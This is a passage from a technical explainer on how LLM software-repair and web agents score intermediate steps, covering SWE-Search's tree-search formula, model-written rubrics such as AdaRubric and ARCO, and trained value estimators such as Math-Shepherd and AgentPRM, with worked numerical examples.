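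A developer could calibrate the scores in SWE-Search without rewriting the prompts. Suppose the developer collects 200 searches and 200 edits that all scored about 60, lets the agent continue from each one, and finds that 45 percent of the searches and 25 percent of the edits lead to a successful repair. The program could then replace a score of 60 with 0.45 for searches and 0.25 for edits. The developer would have to repeat this for other scores, and probably for each new agent, because the chance of success depends on how the agent continues.

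### How a low score shuts out a branch

Antoniades and colleagues do not use a language model to choose which branch to extend. The program calculates a number for each branch and takes the highest:

UCT(s, a) = V(s, a) + C √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)) + α e^(−β(d − 1)) − γ √d

UCT stands for "upper confidence bound for trees", a standard rule in Monte Carlo tree search. V(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s. N(s) is how often the program has visited the state, and N(s, a) is how often it has taken that action there. The square-root term is an exploration bonus, which is larger for branches the program has rarely tried. The last two terms depend on the depth d in the tree, favouring steps near the start and penalising very deep ones. They are the same for all branches that leave the same state.

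The default value of C is 1.41. If the program has visited a state 10 times, the exploration bonus is 1.41 × √(ln 10 / 1), or about 2.1, for a branch tried once and 1.41 × √(ln 10 / 9), or about 0.7, for a branch tried nine times. The difference of 1.4 is large if values run from 0 to 1, where 1.41 is a common setting for C, but very small if they run from −100 to 100.

Suppose the neglected branch is the calendar agent's search and the other is the immediate edit, which has an average score of 60.

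| Score of the search | Search, with bonus | Edit, with bonus | The program extends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (general prompt) | 22.1 | 60.7 | The edit |
| 80 (search prompt) | 82.1 | 60.7 | The search |
| 0.20 (first row, with both scores divided by 100) | 2.3 | 1.3 | The search |

In the first row, the program will not return to the search until the edit's average falls to about 21. More visits to the parent state hardly change this, because the bonus for a branch tried once is only about 3 points even after 100 visits, and SWE-Search runs for at most 100 iterations. In the main experiments, the program also limits each state to three new branches, but this does not force it back to the search very soon. The four levels below the edit have room for 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 states, more than the program has iterations.

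The last row shows that the conclusion depends on whether the program rescales the scores before it applies the formula. The default settings suggest that it does not, because their thresholds of 50 for a low-value state, 55 for a high-value one and 75 for a very high-value one would be meaningless on a scale from 0 to 1. The settings also include bonuses of 20 points that are not in the formula. One of these, judging by its name, goes to a high-value state that has no branches yet. If so, a search that scores 56 gets 20 extra points while one that scores 54 gets none, and the same threshold applies to edits, for which a score of 55 means something else.

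Two other features make a misjudged search even harder to recover. The default settings turn on a "best-first strategy", which normally follows the highest score and gives little or no weight to exploration. The program also abandons states after several low rewards in a row. An agent often begins a repair with two or three searches and requests for context. If the value agent gives them all low rewards, the program may abandon that attempt before the agent has edited anything.

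Scoring the search again would probably not help either, because the value agent runs at a temperature of 0.2, at which a model's replies vary little.

### Repairs and the choice of a patch

Antoniades and colleagues tested SWE-Search on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench with 300 fairly self-contained bugs. They compared SWE-Search with the same adapted agent without tree search. They also measured how often the system found a correct solution within five attempts.

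| Model | Without tree search | SWE-Search | Correct within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 31.0% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.0% | 17.0% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.0% | 24.7% | 25.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 16.3% | 21.0% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.6% | 17.7% | 22.3% |

For Llama, a second table in the paper gives 21.0 percent instead of 17.7. GPT-4o's gain is 16 more bugs out of 300, which could partly be luck, but all five models improved. The paper's headline figure is an average relative improvement of 23 percent, which appears to come from dividing each gain by the new rate instead of the old one. For GPT-4o, 5.3 / 31.0 gives the paper's 17 percent. Dividing by the old rate, as is usual, gives 21 percent for GPT-4o (5.3 / 25.7) and an average of about 30 percent over the five models.

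SWE-Search can run up to 100 iterations on a single bug, so it can use much more computation than one run of the plain agent. Running the plain agent several times on each bug would probably also have fixed more bugs, so part of SWE-Search's advantage comes from making more attempts.

When its search produces several candidate patches, SWE-Search has to choose one to submit. It gives up to five candidates to a "discriminator", in which five agents debate which patch is best over three rounds and a judge agent then decides. When at least one candidate was correct, the discriminator chose a correct one 84 percent of the time, averaged over the five models, compared with 73 percent for choosing the candidate with the highest average score from the value agent. The discriminator did better with every model except GPT-4o-mini, and the gap was smallest for DeepSeek-V2.5.

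The 73 percent suggests that the step scores contain some information about which attempts succeed. It is hard to tell how much without knowing how often a random choice would succeed, which would be often if most of the candidates are correct. The discriminator's reasons may also have little to do with whether a patch works. In an example from Antoniades and colleagues, the agents agreed that three patches were effective and chose one for its clearer documentation. Documentation is a sensible tiebreaker, but the benchmark's tests do not check it.

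According to a summary of *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, a study from Ohio State University, tree search did better than re-ranking complete answers only when the model judging the candidates was at least about 90 percent accurate, and it took 10 to 20 times as long. Those experiments covered mathematics and database queries and measured accuracy differently, so SWE-Search's 73 and 84 percent can't be compared directly with that threshold. It is still unclear whether a faster method would have repaired as many bugs.

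With GPT-4o, the system found a correct solution within five attempts for 34.0 percent of the bugs and submitted one for 31.0 percent, so better selection could have added at most three percentage points. More iterations led to more repairs, but Antoniades and colleagues report that the gains level off because a model can produce only a limited number of distinct solutions, even with feedback. They also found that models are poor at planning how to use the search budget. Different models failed on different bugs, and the other four models together solved 33 that GPT-4o did not.

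These repair rates come from 2024 models and are now mainly of historical interest. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) lists SWE-Search among the systems whose results did not appear on the benchmark's public leaderboards. A later description of the software, in Ecosyste.ms' *Moatless Tools*, reports a solve rate of 70.8 percent on SWE-bench with Claude 4 Sonnet, at $0.63 per bug. It does not mention tree search in connection with that result and refers readers to a separate code repository for SWE-Search. It instead emphasizes tools that put the right code into the prompt. The two results cannot show whether tree search still helps, because the later one used a much stronger model and possibly a different set of bugs.

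### Whether the separate prompts raised the repair rate

All the repair rates for SWE-Search come from the complete system, with tree search, written feedback, flexible plans and debate. Antoniades and colleagues do not report a run that replaced only the separate prompts with the general one. Their evidence for the separate prompts is the pair of outputs and their observation that the value agent became better at interpreting actions. The observation is credible, since they had presumably read many outputs while building the system, but it does not show how many of the additional repairs depended on the prompts. No later study appears to have measured this.

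Running SWE-Search on the same bugs with the general prompt and with the separate prompts would test whether the separate prompts help. A third version would make the experiment more informative. It would use a single prompt that asks the model to estimate the chance that the agent will eventually fix the bug, and explains that searches and plans can raise that chance. If this version did as well as the separate prompts, the original problem was that the general prompt measured the wrong thing. If the separate prompts still did better, models do need different criteria for different kinds of work. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey that calls the design of the value function one of the most critical challenges in this kind of search, supports matching the evaluation to the task. It says that evaluating end states is enough for some tasks, because the intermediate logic is often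 opaque until the code runs. In software repair, the agent can test its edits but not its searches, so one method of evaluation may not suit the whole task.

Detecting the effect of separate prompts through repair rates takes a lot of compute. If they added three percentage points, the agent would repair nine more bugs out of 300. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs at about 31 percent is nearly four points, so one run with each prompt would probably not show which is better. It would take less compute to collect searches, plans and edits from existing trajectories, score each of them under every prompt, and let the agent continue several times from each one. The better prompt's scores will more closely match how often those continuations succeed, both within each type of step and between types.

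## Evaluation criteria written by a model for each task or step

SWE-Search has prompts for searching, planning and editing because its developers knew their agent would do those things. If the agent also queried a database or asked the user a question, someone would have to notice that no prompt covered that action and write one. A hand-written search prompt also has to suit every search, so it can include a general criterion, such as whether a query is necessary, but can't specify which code the agent needs to find for a particular bug.

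Alternatively, a language model can write the criteria. In one call, the model writes a rubric, which is a list of scoring criteria, and a judge applies it in further calls. The rubric can cover a family of tasks, a single task or a single step.

### Criteria from a task description

*ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) gives a model a description of the task and asks it what success would require. The model groups its answers into five dimensions that should not overlap, gives each a weight, and describes five levels of performance with examples, from "broken" to "exemplary". A program checks that the names of the dimensions differ enough, that the weights add up to 1, and that no level is blank. If the rubric fails these checks twice, the program uses a template for the task's domain.

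For SWE-bench, the dimensions were issue understanding, repository navigation, code correctness, test coverage and patch minimality. The system writes one rubric per type of task and reuses it, so the calendar bug would be scored on the same five dimensions as any other bug.

The judge scores every step on every dimension, so a typical eight-step web task takes 40 calls. Each score runs from 1 to 5 and comes with a confidence from 0 to 1, which is low if the step has little to do with the dimension. Ding lists the inputs to each call as the step's reasoning, action and result, and the dimension with its five levels. The list does not include earlier steps, and without them a judge cannot tell that a search repeats a previous one.

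The program combines the step scores for dimension j as

s̄ⱼ = Σₖ sₖⱼ cₖⱼ wₖ / Σₖ wₖ

Here, sₖⱼ is the score of step k, cₖⱼ is the confidence, and wₖ is a weight that rises during the attempt, so the last step counts about 1.65 times as much as the first. The score of the whole attempt is the weighted average of its scores on the five dimensions.

Under this formula, every search lowers the attempt's score for code correctness simply because it counts as a step. Suppose the calendar agent searches three times and then makes a perfect edit. For code correctness, the judge gives each search a 3 with a confidence of 0.1, and the edit a 5 with a confidence of 1. If all steps have equal weight, the result is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 5) / 4, or about 1.5. A version in the paper's appendix divides by the total confidence instead, which gives 5.9 / 1.3, or about 4.5. This version gives little weight to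 steps that don't bear on the dimension, as it should.

### How much the generated criteria add

Ding used GPT-4o as the judge and compared its scores with human judgments on WebArena, ToolBench (tasks that chain calls to online services) and AgentBench (coding, operating-system and database tasks). Three annotators judged 300 pairs of trajectories from each benchmark. The Pearson correlation with the human rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement, averaged 0.77. When GPT-4 scored trajectories without a rubric, the correlation was 0.62.

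The paper's opening figure compares the 0.77 with about 0.46 for a judge with fixed criteria, but the 0.46 is in none of the results tables. The results for WebArena alone give a more detailed comparison.

| Criteria on WebArena | Correlation with humans |
|---|---|
| Fixed and general | 0.51 |
| Fixed and general, scored step by step with as many calls as the full system | 0.68 |
| Fixed, from a template for the domain | 0.65 |
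| Generated, without confidence weighting | 0.72 |
| Generated, without the final filter | 0.75 |
| Generated, full system | 0.79 |

The general criteria were helpfulness, fluency and safety, which suit a chatbot better than an agent that fills in web forms, so they are a weak baseline. The paper gives two results for them that differ by 0.17, without explaining why. The full system beats one by 0.28 and the other by 0.11. Before any of the other improvements, generated criteria scored 0.07 higher than a template for the right domain. A developer who already has sensible criteria for the type of task should therefore expect a much smaller gain than the headline comparison suggests.

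The 0.79 in the last row also calls for caution, because it isn't comparable with the other rows if it covers only the material that the filter kept. The filter rejects attempts that do badly on any one dimension, and it kept only 61.5 percent of the material.

Five experts also rated the rubrics themselves for 60 tasks. The generated rubrics scored 4.3 out of 5 for relevance to the task, compared with 4.6 for rubrics by experts, 3.9 for templates and 2.1 for the general criteria. They sometimes missed specialised concerns, such as handling a CAPTCHA. None of this tests the scores of single steps, because the annotators judged whole trajectories. Ding inspected 50 large disagreements with the annotators and found that the most common problem was too much credit for partial work on all-or-nothing tasks, which occurred in 32 percent of cases.

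### Inspecting the code before writing a checklist

A task description contains little information about the particular program that needs repair, so Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, have an agent examine the code first. The agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, has up to 30 turns to search and read before it writes a checklist for one bug. The criteria cover the extent of the changes, the requirements in the bug report, the program's behaviour when it runs, and integrity, such as not weakening the tests. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3. A judge marks each one as met or not met, and the score is the weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight of all criteria.

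For one bug, a model without access to the code wrote a criterion that a patch should modify the file that generates HTML for a keyboard role. With access, the same model named the class KeyboardTransform in transforms.py, so a judge can check the second criterion with much less guesswork.

Raghavendra and colleagues used the checklists to choose among 16 patches for each bug in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked problems. With patches from Qwen3-Coder-30B, the chosen patch worked for 54.2 percent of bugs, compared with 39.6 percent for a random choice and 50.2 percent for a judge that rated the patches directly. Choosing a working patch whenever one existed would have reached 65.6 percent. Writing the checklists without access to the code lowered the success rate by 1.4 percentage points with these patches and by 4.0 points with patches from a weaker model.

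This method scores only finished work. The judge sees the bug report, the checklist and the final patch, but not the steps that led to the patch. Raghavendra and colleagues left the steps out so that the agent's reasoning would not sway the judge. Applying such a checklist unchanged halfway through an attempt would not work either, because a criterion that requires a change to a certain class stays unmet until the agent edits that class, however good its searches were.

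Detailed criteria can also be wrong. Patches by the projects' own developers all pass the tests, but they averaged only 0.82 on Claude Sonnet 4.5's checklists, partly because some criteria prescribed exactly where to make the edit. For patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 classed 46 percent of the failed criteria as unhelpful, for example because they were redundant or required one particular fix.

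### Criteria for a single step

In *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a new rubric for every step. The agent answers questions about facts that take several searches to find, such as the founding date of the university where Sergei Tokarev was a professor. It can search or submit an answer, and it has a budget of three or six searches.

A small rubric model takes the question, the history and the action as input, but not the action's result. It writes three short criteria, rates the action on each from −1 to 1, and averages the ratings to get the step's score. The score therefore does not depend on luck in what the search returns, and in this respect it resembles an action value.

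The rubric model first learns from examples. One language model attempts the questions, and a stronger one, GPT-5.4, writes criteria and scores for every step. Then the agent and the rubric model train together on the agent's new attempts. The rubric model's training minimises

(Σₜ sₜ − R)²

plus a penalty for straying from the wording it learned at the start. Here, sₜ is the score of step t, and R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The scores of an attempt should therefore add up to its outcome. That makes each one a share of the final reward, where an action value would be an estimate of the whole of it. The formula also doesn't determine how to divide the reward. After a correct answer, scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 fit as well as 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.

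Tian and colleagues describe the criteria as evolving with the agent. This happens indirectly, since the error in the scores changes the network that both writes and scores the criteria, rather than correcting their text. A penalty keeps the wording close to the original.

One study compared training with generated criteria to training with three fixed criteria per dataset and training with no written criteria. On 500 questions from HotpotQA, a Qwen3-4B agent answered 42.8 percent correctly with generated criteria, 38.0 percent with fixed ones and 39.8 percent with none. For a Llama-3.2-3B agent, the corresponding figures were 36.4, 35.0 and 35.2 percent. Generated criteria did best in both cases, but the Llama agent's gain over fixed criteria was only seven questions. More criteria didn't help. When the rubric model wrote nine per step, they covered only about three distinct themes.

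### Whether a rubric belongs to its step

A model asked to write a new rubric for each step could repeat a generic one, such as "the query should be relevant" for every search. Tian and colleagues test for this by showing a judge, GPT-4o-mini, a rubric and four actions from the same attempt, without the question or the history, and asking it to pick the action that the rubric was written for. The judge was right 42 to 55 percent of the time, depending on the dataset and the model, compared with 25 percent for guessing. In another test, the judge saw the full context and rated how specific each rubric was to its step, and the ratings averaged about 4 out of 5.

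The criteria are therefore more than generic text, but the judge still picked the wrong action about half the time. For one question about two astronauts, the rubric asked for "the missing person's birth date" without saying that this person was Hans Schlegel, so the judge chose a search for the other astronaut's birth date.

A rubric can score high on the matching test without being a good rubric. If the calendar agent searches for the code that sets the colour theme, the criterion "looks for the colour theme code" would match the action perfectly but be useless for judging it. The criterion "looks for the code that handles dates" would be far better, but the test would count it as a failure because it would lead the judge to pick a different action.

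Tian and colleagues tested whether the scores were informative by checking how often a step from a correct attempt outscored the same kind of step from a wrong attempt, where chance is 50 percent. The figure was 82 to 87 percent for final answers and 58 to 65 percent for searches. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since an agent can search well and still answer wrongly. But the criteria for searches were about as specific as those for answers, so specific criteria alone did not produce informative scores.

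### One search under three rubrics

Suppose the calendar agent has read the function that formats dates and found nothing wrong. It now searches for the code that converts stored times to the user's time zone, which could plausibly make appointments appear a day early. The scores below are invented and run from 1 to 5.

| Rubric | Criteria and scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| General | Helpfulness 2, fluency 2, safety 5 | 3.0 |
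| For the type of task | Issue understanding 4, repository navigation 5 (the other three dimensions do not apply) | 4.5 |
| For this step | Looks for a cause that would shift dates by a day 5, looks somewhere new 5, is narrow enough to find the conversion code 4 | 4.7 |

The general rubric scores the search too low because a query is neither an answer to the user nor a piece of prose. The other two rubrics give it nearly the same score, so the step-level one hardly seems worth the extra model call.

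The scores differ if the agent instead searches for the date-formatting function a second time. The query is still well formed and still about dates, so a judge that doesn't see the earlier steps could again give it 4 and 5. Under the step-level criteria, the search would score perhaps 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2.0.

That result depends on the rubric's criteria staying the same for the repeated search. A model that writes its criteria after seeing the action might instead write "looks for the function that formats dates", and the repeated search would then score well.

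### Criteria written after seeing the action

The main objection to step-level rubrics is that their criteria may rationalise the action they are meant to judge. ARCO's training partly protects against this. If the rubric model gave a high score to every step of a failed attempt, the scores would add up to more than zero and the training would correct them. But the training corrects only the total, so a bad search can keep a high score if another step's score falls.

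The criteria in the training examples may also reflect hindsight, because GPT-5.4 saw each complete attempt and its final reward when it wrote them. It was instructed to use the context available at each step, but having seen that a search led to a wrong answer, it may have chosen a criterion that the search fails. A version that writes its criteria from the history alone, before the agent acts, would show how much seeing the action matters, but Tian and colleagues did not test one.

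Criteria written in advance can make a judge less accurate, according to Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. They had judges choose the better of two chatbot answers. On the JudgeBench benchmark, GPT-4o was right 55.6 percent of the time without a rubric, 42.9 percent with criteria written from the question alone, and 66.8 percent when the rubric writer also saw eight sample answers. For Llama-3.1-405B, the figures were 57.4, 41.5 and 56.0 percent, so even rubrics written with sample answers did no better than having no rubric. On a second benchmark, both judges did better without a rubric than with either kind. Rubrics beat having none for both judges on both benchmarks only after Shen and colleagues refined them by splitting broad criteria and removing redundant or misleading ones.

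The sample answers were separate from the two answers being judged, so a model writing a rubric may need examples of attempts at the task, but not the attempt being judged. For an agent, these examples could be several other actions from the same state. However, the answers in this test were single responses to chat prompts, and searches may behave differently.

Another safeguard is to exclude criteria that fit every attempt. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) prompts the model to propose a criterion only if a judge would reach different verdicts on failed and successful runs. A criterion that only describes what the agent did will probably fail this check if successful agents did the same. But the check requires finished attempts with known outcomes, which a developer may not have for a new kind of task.

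### Comparing scores when the criteria change

Equal scores under different rubrics may mean different things, as with SWE-Search's separate prompts. Tian and colleagues found that scores varied systematically with a step's position, so during training they compare each step only with others at the same position, such as one second search with another.

Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, avoid part of the problem by writing one rubric for a group of unfinished attempts at the same bug and applying it to all of them. The criteria suit the stage of the work, such as whether the agent has located the relevant code or recovered from a wrong idea. Ideally, the score would equal the value of the state, but they show that for comparisons within a group it is enough if

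s(h) = V(h) + b

where h is an unfinished attempt and b is the same for the whole group. If two attempts have chances of 0.3 and 0.5, scores of 0.6 and 0.8 work just as well. To choose the best attempt, the scores only have to be in the right order. The next group may have a different b, so a program can't compare its scores with these. When the system checks whether new steps have made an attempt worse, it therefore scores the earlier state again under the new criteria.

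With this method, the system chose a working patch for 67.6 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, from eight attempts per bug by the model Nemotron 3 Ultra. The best competing method reached 63.4 percent. Choosing at random would give 58.6 percent, and always choosing a working patch when one existed would give 76.2 percent. Checklists in the style of Raghavendra and colleagues reached 62.8 percent, and they left several attempts tied for first place on 57 percent of the bugs. Yao and colleagues deal with ties by having the model write extra criteria for only the tied attempts.

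Sharing a rubric doesn't help much if different criteria apply to different attempts. Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, pool criteria from six attempts at a task and score each attempt as

R = (p − f) / (p + f)

where p and f are the numbers of criteria it passes and fails. The judge skips criteria that do not apply. An attempt with one pass and no failures scores 1, while one with nine passes and one failure scores 0.8. The agent that did less can come out ahead.

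Fixed criteria can cause the same problem if some of them don't apply to every attempt, and they stop being informative once the agent learns to meet them. In Gandhi and colleagues' training runs on AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps, the pass rate under fixed criteria reached the mid-90s within about 25 training steps. Under generated criteria, it averaged 67 to 74 percent, because the system keeps only criteria that at least one attempt in the group fails. The method also assigns credit to individual steps, based on which steps the judge cites for each verdict.

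| Criteria used in training | Tasks solved, without step credit | Tasks solved, with step credit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 81.1% | 81.9% |
| Generated | 82.1% | 85.3% |

The untrained agent solved 69.4 percent of these 168 tasks, so training with fixed criteria also produced most of the improvement. On a harder set of 417 tasks, the agent trained with the full method solved 61.5 percent, and the one trained with fixed criteria and no step credit solved 60.5 percent. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much the changing criteria add to the variation between training runs, or check that the credit goes to the right steps. They also scored the full method's attempts against the fixed criteria, and the attempts passed 91.3 percent of them. A developer who sets aside one fixed rubric can use it to compare training runs that used different criteria.

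## Value estimators trained on how trajectories end

Even with good criteria, a prompted model's score is only a judgment about a step. Researchers can instead train a language model on many steps whose labels reflect how often the task succeeded afterwards. This produces a value estimator, whose scores are meant to be calibrated chances of success. Human annotators can't provide these labels just by reading the steps, so a program has to derive them from final outcomes, which it can check with tests or a known answer.

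### Rollouts from the same state

The most direct method is to let the agent continue from a state several times and count the successes. If n rollouts end with rewards R₁ to Rₙ, the Monte Carlo estimate of the state's value is

V̂(s) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used rollouts to label steps in mathematical solutions. A model with 7 billion parameters finished each partial solution eight times, and a program compared the answers with the correct one. This labelled every step of about 440,000 solutions without annotators. A version of Llama 2 then wrote 256 solutions to each of 500 problems. A scoring model trained on the labels chose a correct solution for 44.5 percent of the problems, compared with 39.4 percent for a majority vote.

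Eight rollouts give a rough estimate. The standard error is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the true chance of success and n is the number of rollouts. Suppose one query leaves the calendar agent with a 0.6 chance of passing the tests, and another leaves it with a 0.4 chance. Each label then has a standard error of √(0.24 / 8), or about 0.17. The better query gets the higher label 72 percent of the time, ties 14 percent of the time, and gets the lower label 14 percent of the time. Halving the error would take 32 rollouts per state. These errors do less harm in training than in a search because the estimator learns from many similar steps, so the errors partly cancel out.

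*Math-Shepherd* trained on a coarser label because it fits the ordinary way of training a language model. The label is 1 if any of the eight rollouts succeeds and 0 if none does. For an agent, this label hides large differences in the chance of success. In the calendar example, the search left the agent with a 0.9 or a 0.3 chance of success. At least one of eight rollouts succeeds almost every time in the first case and 94 percent of the time in the second, so a lucky search and an unlucky one nearly always get the same label.

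Rollouts also take a lot of computation. Labelling every step of a 64-turn software repair with eight rollouts takes about 16,000 further turns, or 250 times as many as the repair itself. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the number of rollouts for mathematics with a binary search. The search starts with rollouts from the middle of a wrong solution. If any succeeds, the first error must be in the second half, and if none does, it is probably in the first half. The search then repeats on that half, so 64 steps need about six checks. But this finds only the first error. An agent can often undo a mistake, and the first error in a failed repair doesn't show which earlier searches were useful.

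### Learning from the next estimate

Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, needs no additional rollouts. After each step, the program moves its estimate for the old state towards its estimate for the new one:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α [rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

Here, rₜ is the reward for the step, which is zero until the end of the task. The learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves, and a discount factor γ below 1 reduces the weight of later rewards.

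Suppose the estimate before the calendar agent's search is 0.5, α is 0.1 and γ is 1. The search finds the faulty function, and the new state has an estimate of 0.9. The pre-search estimate rises by a tenth of the difference, to 0.54. On a similar bug, the search finds a dozen scattered files and the new state has an estimate of 0.3, so the pre-search estimate falls to about 0.52. Over many bugs, it settles near the average of the estimates that follow the search. The program needs only one attempt at each bug and never has to return to an earlier state.

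A label computed from the next step's estimate is only as accurate as that estimate. Early in training, only the last step has a reliable label, because it leads directly to a real outcome. Information about success then passes backwards through the estimates, so the estimate for a search at the start of a long repair may take many rounds of training to reflect the outcome. Most systems therefore compute each label from a mix of the next few estimates and the final outcome.

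### One score for promise and progress

AgentPRM, the system that Xi and colleagues introduced in November 2025, learns from such mixed targets. For each step t, the estimator outputs a single score Mₜ. The researchers train it for two qualities: promise, which is the action value, and progress, which is the advantage. Training minimises

L = L_Q + βL_A

L_Q = average of ½(Mₜ − Q̂ₜ)²

L_A = average of [(Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Q̂ₜ − Q̂ₜ₋₁)]²

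Q̂ₜ is the target for the action value, and β is 1. The first term penalises errors in the scores, and the second penalises errors in how the scores change from one step to the next.

Suppose the targets for two consecutive steps are 0.5 and 0.6. One estimator outputs 0.7 and 0.8, and another outputs 0.6 and 0.5. The second is closer on both steps, but its values fall where the targets rise. The first has an L_Q of 0.02 and an L_A of zero, while the second has an L_Q of 0.005 and an L_A of 0.04, for a total of 0.045. Training therefore favors the first. An estimator that matched every action value would also get every change right, so the progress term adds no information to the labels. It only affects which errors count most when the estimator can't avoid them all.

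To make the targets, Xi and colleagues run 16 complete attempts at each training task. If later rewards aren't discounted, the target for a step with m steps after it works out as

Q̂ₜ = (1 − λ)(Mₜ + λMₜ₊₁ + … + λᵐ⁻¹Mₜ₊ₘ₋₁) + λᵐR

where R is the final reward and λ is 0.95. Suppose the calendar agent searches, edits and submits a successful repair, and the current scores for the search and the edit are 0.6 and 0.7. The target for the search is then 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.95² × 1, or about 0.97. If the repair fails, the target is about 0.06. The outcome therefore accounts for most of the label. Its weight is still 77 percent at the start of a six-step attempt, but only 38 percent at the start of one with 20 steps.

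Xi and colleagues tested the scores with beam search. In the largest setting, the program tried eight actions from each of eight states and kept the eight new states with the highest scores. The agent was Qwen2.5-3B, and each test set had about 100 tasks.

| Source of the scores | Web shop (success rate) | Grid world (reward) | Crafting game (success rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
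| Model trained to predict the outcome | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Model trained with the outcome as the label for every step | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The gain in the web shop is large, but the 0.7 lead in the grid world could easily be chance. Removing the progress term lowered performance, so it seems to account for part of the gain. During the search, however, the program ranks states by M alone, with no separate bonus for progress.

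The paper also compares the mixed targets with rollout labels. In the web shop, rollouts used 1.9 times as many tokens, and the resulting estimator reached 70.5 percent in the same beam search. But Xi and colleagues used the coarse label, which is 1 if any of 16 rollouts succeeds, so a step that leaves the agent with a 5 percent chance of success is labeled 1 more than half the time. Their method beat this kind of rollout label, but it may not beat a label that averages the 16 results.

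### Progress measured by another model

An agent that nearly always fails gives its own steps almost no signal, so Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a separate model, the prover, and rank steps by

Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a)

π is the model solving the problem, μ is the prover, and α now sets the weight of the prover's advantage. The first term favours steps from which the model is likely to succeed. The second term favours steps that improve the prover's chances, even if the model is still unlikely to succeed.

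A simple way to make a stronger prover is to give the same model K attempts and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability Q and the program can identify a correct answer, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ. For example, Q might be 0.1 after one possible step and 0.3 after another.

| Prover | Chance after the worse step | Chance after the better step | Difference |
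|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Giving the prover four attempts doubles the difference, but with 32 it succeeds from almost anywhere and the difference nearly disappears. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, Setlur and colleagues found that the best-of-4 prover worked better than weaker and stronger ones at every search size. When they used other Gemma models as provers, the 27-billion-parameter model benefited more from a 9-billion-parameter prover than from serving as its own.

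The calculation also shows that the coarse rollout label, which is 1 if any of eight rollouts succeeds, is on average the success rate of a best-of-8 prover. The label can distinguish between steps on very hard tasks, where the average of eight rollouts is usually zero, but it is nearly useless once the agent succeeds fairly often.

A prover's scores also have to agree reasonably well with the model's own on which steps are good. If the prover can solve a problem only with a theorem that the model can't use, it will give high scores to steps that don't help the model. Setlur and colleagues prove that the guaranteed improvement is larger when the prover's advantages differ more across the model's possible steps, and smaller when they conflict with the model's own advantages.

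With the best-of-4 prover, beam search was more than 8 percent more accurate than using an outcome model to choose among complete solutions, for the same amount of computation. All these experiments used math problems, where the model already has all the information in the problem. When few rollouts are available, the researchers recommend labeling steps from many different solutions, with few rollouts per step. When more are available, they say that adding rollouts per step helps more because it reduces the noise in the labels.

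### Labels from a search tree

A tree search tries several continuations from the same state, so it already produces much of the data needed for step labels. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, ran Monte Carlo tree search on training tasks and gave each step the average reward of the attempts that passed through it. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *QLASS*, instead used the best result below each step:

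Q(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + γ max Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)

The maximum is taken over the next actions the agent tried. If a search tries four continuations of a step and only one passes the tests, the average is 0.25 and the maximum is 1, ignoring discounting. The average describes an agent that keeps choosing as it did before, while the maximum describes one that always finds the best continuation, which is closer to how an agent behaves when a good estimator guides it. But one lucky success is enough to raise the maximum, and a step with ten continuations is more likely to have one than an equally good step with two.

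Zhai and colleagues trained their estimator on pairs of actions instead of on the averages. They took the most successful attempt in each tree and paired each of its actions with the lowest-valued alternative from the same state. The 1.3-billion-parameter estimator learned to prefer the action from the successful attempt. They argue that limited tree search gives inaccurate values but is usually good enough to tell a better action from a worse one. The resulting scores can rank two actions from the same state, but training does not make a given score correspond to a particular chance of success. Training also treats any wasted step in the best attempt as the better action in its pair. Even so, guiding the small agent Phi-3-mini with these scores improved its performance in a simulated web shop by 103 percent, and the guided agent did better than GPT-4o-mini.

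Lin and colleagues trained their estimator to predict the values directly. They kept the trees small by branching only in roughly the first three to five steps. If an attempt ended with zero reward, the program also stopped branching from any unexpanded steps on that path. When the trained estimator guides an agent, the agent proposes several actions at each step and takes the one with the highest score.

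On 134 unfamiliar household tasks in the text-based simulator ALFWorld, an agent guided by the estimator earned an average reward of 82.8, compared with 67.2 without guidance. Using the true reward to choose the best of six complete attempts reached only 69.4. Choosing this way can't help if all six attempts fail, whereas guidance at each step can lead the agent to an attempt it would not otherwise have made. In one task, the agent without guidance cooled a lettuce and put it on the counter, then opened and closed the fridge until it ran out of steps. The estimator gave a high score to cooling the lettuce and only 0.10 to closing the fridge.

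### Looking ahead without any reward

All of these methods need to know which attempts succeeded. Self-Taught Lookahead, the method in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, does without that knowledge. A prompted model first scores the states that the agent can reach in one more action. The label for the current state is then

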